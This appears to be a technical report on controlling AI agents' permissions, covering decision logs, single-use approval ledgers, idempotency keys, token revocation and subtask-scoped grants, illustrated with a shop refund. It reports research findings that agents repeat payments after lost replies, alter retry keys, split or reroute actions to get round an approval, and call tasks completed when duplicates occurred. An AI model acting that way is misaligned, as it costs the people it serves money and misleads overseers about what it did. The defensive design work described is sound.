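These figures come from synthetic experiments on one family of software, and the external requests in them were calls to models, not payments. All 160,076 sound cuts for continuing also lie before the log's first external request, when there is no request yet to repeat. Nakajima's audit does not cover whether an action was authorized, but a shop can use it to ask a vendor that promises "deterministic replay" which of the seven assertions the product supports.

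### The refund after the limit falls to $30

Suppose that on 1 December the shop publishes version 18 of its refund policy, which lowers the maximum refund from $50 to $30. In March the auditor finds the $48 refund from October and wants to know whether it broke the rules. The answer depends on what the shop kept:

| What the shop kept | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor can't establish |
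|---|---|---|
| A grant record | The manager approved up to $50 at 14:02, under version 17 | Whether anything checked the call at 15:00, and against which facts |
| A PDP with no record of past inputs | Version 18 denies a $48 refund | What version 17 answered in October |
| The capability token and the call | The issuer allowed up to $50 on order 1182 until 18:00, and the call was within that | Why the issuer allowed it |
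| A decision record with all three inputs | Version 17 allowed the refund and version 18 would deny it | Whether the recorded facts were true |

A PDP without versioned inputs is the most misleading, because rerunning an old request shows how the PDP would decide it with current inputs, not with the inputs it had at the time. An auditor who didn't know about the December change might report a violation.

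If the authorization server derived the permissions in the grant record by narrowing, as in McGuinness's draft, the auditor can repeat that step with version 17. This reproduces the decision to grant the permissions, but not the decision to allow a particular call an hour later.

A token check is the easiest decision to reproduce because it has few inputs. The shop has to save the token, though, since an agent has no reason to keep one after it expires. The shop also has to keep old verification keys. If the refund service revokes a macaroon by deleting its root key, nobody can verify that macaroon afterwards, and the shop loses that evidence. Replaying the token check would still return Allow even if the bank had reversed the payment at 14:30.

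### What a PDP has to log

A PDP can close the gap by logging its inputs with each answer. Open Policy Agent (OPA), whose language Rego appeared earlier, can do this already. Following the fields in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, an entry for the refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "decision_id": "4f1c07...",
  "labels": { "app": "refund-pdp", "version": "v1.19.0" },
  "bundles": { "refunds": { "revision": "refund-policy:v17" } },
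  "path": "refunds/allow",
  "input": {
    "agent": "support-agent",
    "task": "case-311",
    "amount_usd": 48,
    "time": "2026-10-15T15:00:00Z",
    "order": {
      "id": "1182",
      "refund_task": "case-311",
      "refund_limit_usd": 50,
      "refund_deadline": "2026-10-15T18:00:00Z",
      "refunded": false,
      "payment_reversed": false
    }
  },
  "result": true,
  "timestamp": "2026-10-15T15:00:00Z"
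}
```

A bundle is a package of policy that OPA loads, and its revision identifies the version. With this entry and a saved copy of version 17, the auditor can rerun the decision.

The entry is complete because the PEP sent the order data as part of the input. If the policy fetched that data itself during the evaluation, the input would contain only the order number. OPA can record the fetched data in the `nd_builtin_cache` field, which holds the output of functions that can return different results each time, such as web requests. But when an entry is too big to upload, OPA drops that field and sends the rest. Sending the data in the input is therefore safer, because the decisions that relied on the most outside data are the most likely to lose their record of it.

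Whole entries can also go missing. OPA uploads its logs periodically, discards entries above any rate limit the operator sets, and lets the operator exclude decisions from the log. A shop that logs only denials to save space will have no record of allowing the $48 refund. For payments, it would be better to store the entry before sending the money, as He and Yu do with their evidence.

A log may not contain the facts an auditor needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses 64 synthetic cases in which an investigator needs to establish facts such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Many of the cases have some of the evidence removed. A check that accepted any case with a trace of the decision wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 75% of the cases, and a check for a signed or hash-chained ledger entry did so in 50%. A scorer that looked at each required fact never made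 that mistake, but its average accuracy was only 56.25%. Solozobov built the cases to contain such gaps, so the percentages don't show how common the gaps are in practice.

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes a prototype that evaluates several ways to reach a goal, removes those that policy forbids, picks one, and records the reasons. Chernov could answer all six of the paper's audit questions from this record, but only two from an ordinary log of one request and one verdict. The comparison somewhat favors the prototype, because two of the questions were about alternatives, which a system that judges a single request never has.

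Chernov also re-derived 10 of 10 choices from the record alone. This is a weaker check than decision replay because it repeats only the final choice among options the record already lists as having passed the policy. It does not evaluate the policy again, so it would not detect an error in the original policy check. The prototype also saved no snapshot of the context.

If a replay gives a different answer from the log, the auditor needs to find out why. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a replay that recomputes the stored items and checks for four problems: missing evidence, a record that doesn't match its own contents, a changed policy, and a materially different risk assessment. A changed policy may have an innocent explanation, such as the new limit in December. A record that doesn't match its own contents is more worrying because someone may have altered it.

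### Testing past actions against a new policy

Once the shop can replay decisions, it can also test version 18 of the policy before publishing it. It evaluates October's refund requests under the new version and lists the decisions that change. Fatmi did this with a stricter policy and found that it denied some actions that had been permitted, but doesn't report how many.

Companies already use this technique for ordinary access rules. Uber built a simulator after an accidental policy change left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* replays access attempts from the last 90 days. Both run each past request under the current policy and the proposed one, then compare the two results. If they compared the proposed policy's result with the logged answer instead, changes made since the request would show up as effects of the proposal.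 Styra, which sells a management system for OPA, offers a simpler version that loads one logged input into the current policy.

These tools would need some work before they could test a refund limit. Uber stores only the distinct combinations of person or service, action and resource, which keeps the logs small but would lose the $48. Uber's simulator doesn't yet cover policies that depend on attributes, because it may not have access to those attributes. Google's simulator reports "unknown" for rules with conditions and fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries. It also misses access held through a narrowed token, so it doesn't report that the token's holder would lose access if an administrator removed a role from the account that issued it.

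Limits on totals cause a subtler problem. Suppose the shop also caps each agent's refunds at $150 a day, and that the agent made five requests on one day in October:

| Request | Total already refunded | Answer in October | Version 18, recorded total | Version 18, recalculated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | $0 | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| $50 | $48 | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| $28 | $98 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
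| $12 | $126 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| $30 | $138 | Deny | Deny | Allow |

In October, the PDP denied the last request, for $30, because it would have brought the total to $168. Under version 18, the agent would have refunded only $40 by then, so the PDP would have allowed the request. A replay that uses the recorded total would wrongly deny it, because version 18 would have changed the earlier decisions and therefore the total. The simulation has to run the requests in order and update the total as it goes.

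Even then, it can't predict what the agent would have done. After a denial at $48, the agent might have offered the customer $30, and the log contains no such request.

### Where replay falls short

Some systems use a language model as one of the evaluators, for example to judge whether a customer's complaint is plausible. The model may answer differently when the decision is checked later, either by chance or because the provider has replaced it. Solozobov requires anyone who uses a model to judge evidence to report the model, the prompt version and how much its verdicts vary between runs. An authorization log should contain at least the model and the prompt version.

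The practical solution is to treat the model's answer as part of the state. If the log shows that the model rated the complaint plausible at 15:00, the auditor can replay the fixed rules that used the rating and confirm that they produced the right decision from it. This doesn't verify the rating itself. Running the model again could provide some evidence about the rating, though a different answer in March wouldn't prove that anything went wrong in October.

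Keeping the data needed for replay can conflict with privacy. A complete log of refund decisions may contain names, addresses and payment details, which a shop has good reasons not to keep for years. Open Policy Agent can erase or replace chosen fields before uploading a log entry, and it lists the affected fields in the entry. Erasing a customer's name doesn't prevent replay if no rule uses it, but if a rule compares the delivery address with the billing address, the decision can't be replayed once either is erased.

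The PEP can avoid some of this by sending the result of the comparison, `addresses_match: true`, instead of the addresses, but the auditor then has to trust the PEP's comparison. Replacing private values with hashes is risky, because an attacker can guess a phone number or birth date from its hash, just as the auditor guessed the small state. If a rule needs the private data itself, the shop can keep that data in a separate store with tighter access and delete it after a set period, after which the decision can no longer be replayed.

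A reproducible decision can still be wrong, and replaying it on a second, independent engine can reveal errors that the original engine would repeat. Chernov's prototype originally allowed anything that no rule prohibited, whereas Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. Given Cedar policies, the prototype would have wrongly allowed every request that no rule covered, and replaying those decisions would have produced the same answers. Chernov discovered the mistake only when trying to express Cedar's example policies in the prototype. After the correction, the prototype agreed with Cedar's own engine on 78 of 81 test requests and denied the other three, which Cedar allowed.

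A second engine can't detect an error in the facts used for the decision. If the PDP read an outdated copy of the order database and missed the bank's reversal, both engines return Allow, and a reviewer can find the error only by checking the bank's own records.

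## What stops one approval from being used twice?

Suppose order 1182 came to $120 and the agent refunds $48 of it at 15:00. The payment processor sends the money, but its reply gets lost, so at 15:01 the agent requests authorization again, receives a new single-use token and refunds another $48.

The payment service may not block a repeated refund. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* explains that the company's server rejects a second full refund, because refunds can't exceed the original charge, but processes two identical partial refunds. Stripe also allows partial refunds until the full charge has been refunded, according to *Create a refund*. The shop's policy may not block the repeat either. It forbids refunds on orders marked `refunded`, but the shop sets that flag when it learns that the money went out, and the reply never came. The PDP therefore receives the same facts at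 15:01 as at 15:00 and returns Allow again.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose CapLease in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* to prevent repeated use of one approval. The system keeps a durable record of every approval and counts all uses against it, no matter how many tokens the agent obtains.

### What makes two requests the same approval?

CapLease identifies an approval by three things:

authorization = (canonical action, confirmation event, budget)

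The canonical action covers the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource, so the manager has to confirm a refund of exactly $48 rather than one of up to $50. The confirmation event is the manager's click at 14:02, and the budget is the number of uses that click allows, which is one in this case.

Including the confirmation event lets the system distinguish a repeat from a new decision. If a second item on the order breaks next week and the manager approves another $48 refund, the action is identical but the click is new, so the refund gets its own budget. However, if the confirmation screen creates a new identifier whenever the manager reloads the page, one decision can produce two budgets.

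CapLease stores the agent, session, task and policy version separately. These fields restrict who may use an approval, but changing them doesn't create a new approval. A worker that takes over after a crash finds the existing record and its remaining budget.

Xu and colleagues call each permitted use a slot, and they set three bounds for a budget of *b*:

- Issuance: the system makes at most *b* slots available.
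- Admission: at most *b* slots reach execution.
- Effects: the action happens at most *b* times in the outside world.

### Issued, Prepared, Committed

Each slot moves through three states in a ledger, a database that must never lose or roll back an entry:

1. **Issued.** The ledger looks for a record with the same action and confirmation. It returns that record if there is one, and otherwise creates it.
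2. **Prepared.** Just before the call, the ledger changes the slot from Issued to Prepared in one indivisible step. If two workers try at once, only one succeeds. The ledger also computes an idempotency key for the slot.
3. **Committed.** The tool returns a receipt with the same key, and the ledger closes the slot.

An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request. As Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes, Stripe saves its first response to a key and returns that response to any retry. If the retry has different parameters, Stripe returns an error. CapLease computes the key from its own record:

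key = H(record identifier, slot number, tool)

Here H is a hash function. With the key, the lost reply no longer costs the shop $48:

| Event | Single-use tokens alone | CapLease |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests the refund | Server issues token 1 | Ledger creates a record with one slot |
| Call begins | Server marks token 1 as spent | Slot becomes Prepared, with a key |
| Processor pays, reply is lost | Customer has $48 | Customer has $48 |
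| Agent asks again | Server issues token 2 | Ledger returns the same record |
| Second call | Processor pays again | Processor recognizes the key and returns the first result |
| Total refunded | $96 | $48 |

The proof that CapLease keeps its bounds follows these steps. The ledger never creates more than *b* slots for one action and confirmation. Only one request can move a given slot to Prepared, so there are no more admissions than slots. Every retry of a slot carries the same key, so a service that honors keys produces at most one effect per admission. Together:

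effects ≤ admissions ≤ slots issued ≤ *b*

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key made from the agent's identifier, the action, its contents and a time interval. With hourly intervals, a request at 15:59 and its retry at 16:01 would have different keys, as would two attempts by different workers. CapLease avoids both problems because its key depends on the approval's record.

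### What if the payment service ignores the key?

The first inequality fails if the processor ignores keys. Suppose the processor pays at 15:00 and the shop's software crashes before it receives the receipt. After the restart, the ledger shows the slot as Prepared, as it would if the crash had come just before the call. CapLease retries with the same key, and the processor sends another $48. The ledger has issued one slot and admitted it once, but the processor has produced two effects. Xu and colleagues ran this case as a control and got duplicates.

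Having the agent look for the refund before trying again can't always work, as Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. The network may have lost the first request, or the request may still be waiting in a queue. The agent finds no refund in either case, so if it eventually retries when the request is lost, it will also retry when the request is only delayed. The delayed request then goes through as well as the retry.

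Waiting helps only if someone knows how long a request can stay in transit. In Li's simulations with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that waited an hour before checking completed tasks without duplicates 84% of the time, and episodes took 50 minutes on average. Software that attached keys automatically raised the success rate to 94% and cut the time to a minute and a half.

A service without keys can offer a different safeguard. Wix lets the caller include in a refund request the amount it has on record as already refunded. The first request lists $0 and succeeds, bringing the refunded total to $48. An identical retry fails because $0 no longer matches that total. But if the software looks up the total again before retrying, it will send $48 and the second refund will go through.

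Keys also expire. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API, and that reusing a key after its removal can execute a new request. After that window, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one until the caller knows what happened. CapLease's recovery step would therefore be unsafe for a slot that had been stuck in Prepared for more than 24 hours.

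When a request's outcome is unknown, *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) keeps the use reserved. It allows a replacement only after the provider confirms that the first request had no effect and that it will reject that request if it arrives late. In 30 trials in Stripe's test mode, Stripe cancelled the first payment, refused a later attempt to confirm it, and then accepted one replacement. If a provider can't give these guarantees, AID-Guard never retries automatically. A customer may then wait for a refund until an employee has checked the processor's records, which still seems better than paying the refund twice.

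### How often do agents ask twice?

Xu and colleagues gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three runs of each combination. In 4,036 of the 10,152 runs, or 39.8%, the agent requested an equivalent action again:

| Outcome | Runs with a repeat request |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

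The rates for the three families ranged from 36% to 44%. These are rates of requests, not double payments, because a control outside the model can still refuse a request.

Li counted actual duplicates across 25,930 episodes with nine recent models. When the reply was lost, six frontier models told to do everything exactly once duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. But they duplicated it in 56% of episodes when the first request was still in transit, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice. Better models may therefore make the 58% figure out of date without making the ledger unnecessary.

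When every tool that needed a key accepted one, the duplicate rate Li measured fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to it. This is a good reason for the ledger, rather than the model, to create the key. The shop also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, because the agent described the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that had one.

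### A token and a ledger with the same protection

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a grant that works once, for one exact operation. Xu and colleagues compared controls by running each one on 282 matched workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are published systems that check whether an agent may take a proposed action. Server Ledger has the same records and transitions as CapLease, but it keeps the approval's terms on the server and gives the calling software only a reference to them.

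The table shows how often each failure got through:

| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
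| Use counting only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CapLease and Server Ledger prevented reuse equally well, so the protection comes from the durable state, not the token. An organization can choose between them on other grounds.

Most of the figures for new tokens follow from the designs, because a system that keeps no record of used approvals has no basis for refusing a second token. The 100% figure for SUDP also depends on software being able to derive several grants from one earlier confirmation. Yu and colleagues, however, require a fresh authorization for each grant, usually from a person with a signing device. If the manager has to sign again, the second refund has its own approval, although a careless one.

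The crash tests are more informative because they could have exposed mistakes in the implementation. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process in 12,000 schedules covering twelve failure points, and found no excess admissions, and no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service honored keys. In separate tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, legitimate callers could use all 1,128 budgets in full, so CapLease's safety doesn't come from refusing every request.

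Windley demonstrated the use of denials as feedback but did not measure its effect, which these tests did. Of 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 when given a plain refusal, 37 when given structured feedback, and 55 when they used the reason for the refusal to replan.

### Repeats that look like new actions

A ledger can detect a repeated request only if both requests have the same canonical action, the normalized form that decision records also use. Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that were not matched from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules never treated two different actions as the same, an error that could have blocked a legitimate refund.

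After a timeout, an agent may also change the action by altering the arguments, splitting the request or switching tools, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. It might try refunds of $30 and $18, or give the customer $48 in store credit. CapLease would refuse these under the manager's original confirmation, which covers one exact action. But if the shop's policy lets agents make small refunds without asking, each refund could pass as a new action. The shop could instead budget $50 for order 1182 across all its payment tools. The first attempt would reserve $48, leaving $2, so the $30 refund and the store credit would both fail.

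An agent and those it delegates to also need a shared budget. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one, and together they buy two. CapLease prevents this by deducting each delegated budget from the parent's. In AGENTCAP, Suresh and Gao require a child token's budget to be no larger than its parent's, but that rule alone would still allow a parent with one use to have two children with one use each.

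Wrong labels do far more damage. CapLease relies on trusted descriptions of what each tool does, and when those were correct, no unsafe action got through in 9,584 security cases. When Xu and colleagues marked tools with side effects as read-only, 97.1% of the cases became unsafe. Treating outside text as if it had the user's authority made 94.1% unsafe, while leaving out the organization's policy affected only 1.5%. Signing a tool's description stops an attacker from changing it, but doesn't correct a developer's mistake, such as labelling `issue_refund` as read-only. A shop with a handful of payment tools can guard against such mistakes with little effort by having a second person review the labels.

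### Can a PDP count uses?

The 282 workflows show that authority checks allow repeated use when they keep no record of past uses, but not that a PDP must lack such a record. Server Ledger is a central service that answers requests from stored state, much like a PDP with a use counter, although Xu and colleagues didn't test an engine such as Cedar with a ledger attached.

Fresh facts alone don't give a policy decision point (PDP) a record of which approvals have been used. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes checking an approval at the moment an action takes effect, but notes that the check doesn't use up the approval. Applications that need single use must declare an approval that the action consumes.

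The shop could store `uses_left` with the order and have its Cedar policy require a value above zero, but the policy can't reduce the counter. If two workers request a refund at the same moment while `uses_left` is 1, the PDP allows both. Zhou and Zhang therefore require the system to check and reserve a use in one indivisible step. After the PDP returns Allow, the PEP would try to reserve the slot in the ledger, then send the refund with the slot's key if that succeeds or block the call if it fails. Suresh and Gao similarly put the initial number of calls in the token and have the gateway check how many remain.

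If the refund is store credit in the shop's own database, the shop can use up the approval and add the credit in a single transaction, so a crash can't leave one done without the other. Santos-Grueiro's design works this way for services that can consume a single-use grant together with the change it permits. A refund to a bank card goes through a processor that doesn't share the shop's database, so the shop still needs the idempotency key.

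## How quickly can permission be withdrawn?

A ledger of uses stops the agent from refunding order 1182 twice, but it doesn't help a manager who wants to prevent the first refund. Suppose the customer phones at 15:00 to say that the kettle works after all, and the manager withdraws permission for the refund. The agent may still be able to make the refund for a few seconds or for three hours, depending on what the policy enforcement point (PEP) reads before it allows a call.

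### The exposure window for each method

A PEP that checks a token offline reads only the token and its own clock. The cancellation changes neither, so the token works until it expires:

window = expiry time − time of cancellation

If permission is cancelled at 15:00, a five-minute token issued at 14:57 has two minutes left. In the worst case, the agent received its token just before the cancellation and has nearly the whole five minutes.

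A grant record that controls token issuance has the same worst case. Under McGuinness's draft, the agent can't get a new token after 15:00, but one issued at 14:59:59 for 300 seconds works until 15:04:59. Without the record, the agent could renew its token and carry on until 18:00. If the agent holds several tokens, it keeps access until the last one expires.

With a policy decision point (PDP), two delays add up. The cancellation takes time to reach the data that the PDP reads, and the PEP may reuse an earlier answer to save time:

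window = propagation delay + cache lifetime

Suppose the policy decision point (PDP) uses data that can be up to 10 seconds old, and the policy enforcement point (PEP) reuses each answer for 60 seconds. Permission is withdrawn at 15:00:00. The PEP asks at 15:00:09, the PDP reads the old data and returns Allow, and the PEP reuses that answer until 15:01:09. The two delays add up in the same way when a PEP reads grant records from a copy of the database.

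Agents work quickly, so it helps to convert the windows into calls. An agent that makes two calls a second can make 2 × 300 = 600 more calls with a five-minute token:

| What the PEP relies on | Worst-case window | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| A token valid until 18:00, checked offline | 3 hours | 21,600 |
| A five-minute token that the agent can renew only while its grant is active | 5 minutes | 600 |
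| A PDP with a 10-second delay and a 60-second cache | 70 seconds | 140 |
| A PDP with a 10-second delay and no cache | 10 seconds | 20 |

The refund on order 1182 is a special case because the ledger allows only one. An agent that reads customer records could retrieve 600 names and addresses in 600 calls. If it has passed narrower tokens to five workers that each make two calls a second, they could make 3,000 calls in the same time. Limiting how many times a token can be used therefore also limits the damage when withdrawal is slow.

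### Shorter token lifetimes

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire sooner. Cutting the lifetime from 300 seconds to 30 reduces the 600 calls to 60, and the shop doesn't need a new component.

Shorter token lifetimes give the authorization server more work, though. A thousand agents need about 3 new tokens a second if each token lasts five minutes, and about 33 if each lasts 30 seconds. The agents also depend more on that server, because if it goes down, an agent with a fresh 30-second token must stop within 30 seconds instead of five minutes. Clock errors matter more too, because a PEP whose clock is 10 seconds slow extends a 30-second token by a third.

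If the shop keeps shortening the tokens' lifetime, it eventually needs a new token for every call. The authorization server then makes a decision for every call, as a PDP would, and the shop loses the main advantage of checking tokens offline.

### Revocation and introspection in OAuth

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for cancelling a token before it expires. An application sends the token to the authorization server, which checks that it issued the token to that application and then invalidates the token.

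Revocation that requires holding the token suits a user who logs out or uninstalls an app, but not a manager who wants to stop an agent, because the agent's software holds the token and a misled agent has no reason to give it up. McGuinness therefore requires a separate way for the manager, the user or an administrator to revoke a Mission by its identifier, without holding any token.

The standard describes invalidation as immediate but acknowledges that it may take time to reach some servers. The delay is longer for self-contained tokens, which the refund service checks without contacting the authorization server. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that revoking these tokens immediately would require the two to communicate, and that no standard for this existed in 2013. They also require authorization servers to support revoking refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that applications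 use to get new access tokens, but only recommend it for access tokens. Revoking the agent's refresh token may therefore leave its current access token working.

The alternative is a token that only refers to data on the authorization server. The refund service has to check the token with that server on every call, so a revocation takes effect on the next call.

Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, standardized a way to ask that question for both kinds of token. The refund service sends the token to the authorization server, which makes all the checks that apply, such as expiry, signature and revocation, and reports whether the token is active. The service may cache the answer, but Richer warns that a revoked token can still work until the cached answer expires, and suggests turning caching off in highly sensitive systems.

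If a thousand agents each make two calls a second, introspection without caching requires 2,000 queries a second. A ten-second cache reduces this to about 100 but allows each agent up to 20 more calls after a revocation. Tokens that expire after ten seconds would put roughly the same load on the server, but introspection is more flexible because the shop can turn off caching for refunds and keep it for reading orders without changing the tokens.

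McGuinness extends introspection to Missions. The server reports a token as active only if both the token and its Mission are valid. After the manager cancels, a shortened response would look like this:

```json
{
  "active": false,
  "mission": {
    "id": "msn_7Kq2vX9bT4mR1zL8nP5cW3yD",
    "state": "revoked"
  }
}
```

Richer advises servers not to explain why a token is inactive, because the explanation reveals internal information. McGuinness departs from this advice so that the refund service can tell a cancelled task from a faulty token, but limits the explanation to services entitled to receive it. A response that the token is active doesn't prove that the agent holds the token's private key, so the refund service has to check that itself.

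### Revocation lists and pushed events

With a published list of revoked tokens, as in Coetzee's design, the PEP doesn't have to send a query for each token. At one bit per token, a list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) specifies a status list for several formats, including JSON Web Tokens, a signed format common in OAuth. In November the specification was in the final editing queue before publication as an IETF standard, so it is much closer to completion than the agent drafts.

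The window for a revocation list is the time between publications plus the time between downloads. If the shop publishes a new list every 30 seconds and the PEP fetches it every 60, a revoked token can work for another 90 seconds, or 180 calls, so the list is of little use for tokens that last only a minute. The PEP also needs to refuse all calls once its copy of the list passes a maximum age. Otherwise, an attacker who blocked the download could keep a revoked token working until it expires.

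Shared Signals avoids the wait between downloads by pushing each event to subscribed services as a signed message. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define the events for changes in access. The profile is known as CAEP, and the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved it and the Shared Signals Framework as final specifications in September 2025. If the manager ended the agent's session at 15:00, the refund service might receive this:

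```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "jti": "evt-7731",
  "iat": 1792076402,
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "agent-session-88" },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1792076400,
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Manager cancelled case-311" }
    }
  }
}
```

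The two timestamps show that the login service wrote the message two seconds after the revocation. If the message arrives immediately, the agent has time for about four calls. In CAEP's sample message, the gap is 168 seconds, enough for 336 calls. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a pushed event can still be late if the service is slow to send it.

Because the message above ends the whole session, it would also stop the agent's work on other orders. CAEP has another event that carries new values for a token's fields. The shop could use it to lower the refund limit to zero, provided that the refund service acts on it. McGuinness has a companion draft for sending changes in a Mission's state through Shared Signals, which would be closer to cancelling a single task.

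Messages can get lost, and when none arrive, a PEP can't distinguish a quiet period from a failed connection. The shop therefore still needs short-lived tokens as a fallback, which limit the worst-case delay to the token's lifetime. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for compatible products and describes how to use the events for revoked sessions and changed credentials. A product can comply without supporting every use, so a buyer should ask whether it handles revoked sessions.

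### The Salesloft Drift revocation

Attackers stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites, to customers' Salesforce databases. According to Google's threat intelligence team, the attackers began exporting customers' data on 8 August 2025. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations.

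Mass revocation cut off every customer's connection, including any that the attackers hadn't used. That was reasonable to stop the theft, but the attackers had already had twelve days. Earlier detection would have shortened that time, but faster revocation wouldn't have, because the exposure window starts only when somebody withdraws the permission.

The revocation also left other credentials working. The attackers had searched the exported data for passwords and Amazon access keys, which customers then had to replace themselves. Google later found that the attackers had used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a few Google Workspace accounts, and revoked those tokens separately. To revoke everything quickly, a company needs to know every service an application holds tokens for.

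Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a standard request for revoking all of one user's tokens and making that user log in again. The Drift case called for revoking all of one application's tokens across many users. For the shop, revoking every token that belongs to the manager would stop the support agent, but it would also lock the manager out. (Parecki's proposal is an individual draft, and its February version had an expiry date of 29 August.)

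### When a PDP reads old data

A PDP can return an outdated decision even if the PEP caches nothing. Large systems keep copies of permission data in many places, and a check reads the nearest copy, which may be a few seconds old.

Google's Zanzibar, which handles permissions for services such as Drive and YouTube, was designed around this problem. It stores permissions as relationships between an object and a user. For the shop, one might look like this:

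`case:311#reader@support-agent`

This means the support agent is a reader of case 311. To answer a request, Zanzibar looks for a relationship, or a chain of them, that connects the agent to the case.

Suppose the manager removes the agent from case 311 at 15:00:00. A colleague who knows this adds the customer's bank details to the case at 15:00:03. At 15:00:05 the agent asks to read the case, and the PDP checks a copy of the authorization data from 14:59:58, which still lists the agent as a reader. The agent therefore sees bank details that the colleague added only because the agent had been removed. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "new enemy" problem.

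Always reading the newest data would prevent it, but would make every check slower. Zanzibar instead uses a consistency token, which Google calls a "zookie". It grants no permission and only encodes a point in time:

1. When the colleague saves the bank details, the application asks Zanzibar for a zookie and stores it with the new version of the case.
2. When the agent asks to read that version, the application sends the zookie with the check.
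3. Zanzibar must use permission data at least as recent as the zookie. The removal came before the bank details, so the check finds it and denies access.

Checks on older content can still use the nearby copy, so the agent might read the previous version of the case for a few seconds after losing access. This does less harm because the agent could already have read that version.

For a refund, the shop wants the cancellation to take effect and has no new content to protect. Zanzibar also returns a zookie when someone changes a permission, so the shop could store the cancellation's zookie with order 1182 and send it with every refund check. This works only if the refund service reads the order from an up-to-date database. Otherwise it may miss the new zookie, and the PDP may again use the old permission.

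### Ending a permission with its subtask

All of these methods require somebody to decide that a permission should end. Often nobody does, because the agent moves from one step to the next and keeps its access. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) found that keeping stored approvals after their original task ends makes attacks on agents more likely to succeed.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, proposes PORTICO, a system for coding agents that ends a permission automatically with the subtask that needed it. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to `src/api.py`, a test file and the test command:

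1. The agent asks for access to a second file, `src/serialization.py`. The task's contract, a set of rules written beforehand, allows this.
2. PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing the file. Each is a reference that works only for this task, file and operation, and only while the grant is open.
3. The agent edits the file.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO closes the grant. The handles disappear from the tools that the model sees at its next step.
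5. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses the call.

The model may still remember the file's name, but the name gives no access. PORTICO closes a grant only after a trusted event, such as a test that it ran itself, a signal from the software that manages the workflow, or a person's decision. The grant stays open if the model only writes that it has finished. For the refund, suitable events would be the payment processor's receipt or the withdrawal of the customer's complaint. The shop would still have to list these events in advance, but the manager wouldn't have to remember that the grant is open.

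Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them:

| | PORTICO | Same system without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later reuses rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Forbidden late writes carried out, in a separate test | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The difference in reuse follows from the design, since a system that never withdraws permission will keep accepting old handles. The completed tasks are more informative, because they show that the agent could finish its work even though PORTICO withdrew access during the tasks.

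In a harder test, which covered 42 combinations of real software projects and model setups, agents completed all 42 tasks without withdrawal but only 31 with PORTICO. The failures occurred when a contract closed a grant too early or offered no trusted way to reopen it, or when the model didn't ask for access again. A support agent could fail in the same way if the shop withdrew the agent's access to an order before the agent had told the customer about the refund.

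Hiding expired handles from the model might also stop it from trying to use them. In one test, PORTICO had to block 67 forbidden proposals, compared with 84 when the model saw a broader set of options under the same rules. In another, PORTICO had to block 48, compared with 39 for the broader set. The evidence for this benefit is weak, although neither setup let a forbidden action through.

PORTICO's guarantee holds only if every tool call goes through it and its catalogue correctly describes what each call does, which is difficult for shell commands that can do almost anything. The contract must also be correct, because PORTICO will enforce a rule even if it grants too much. PORTICO must also be notified that a subtask has ended before it checks the agent's next call.

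### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

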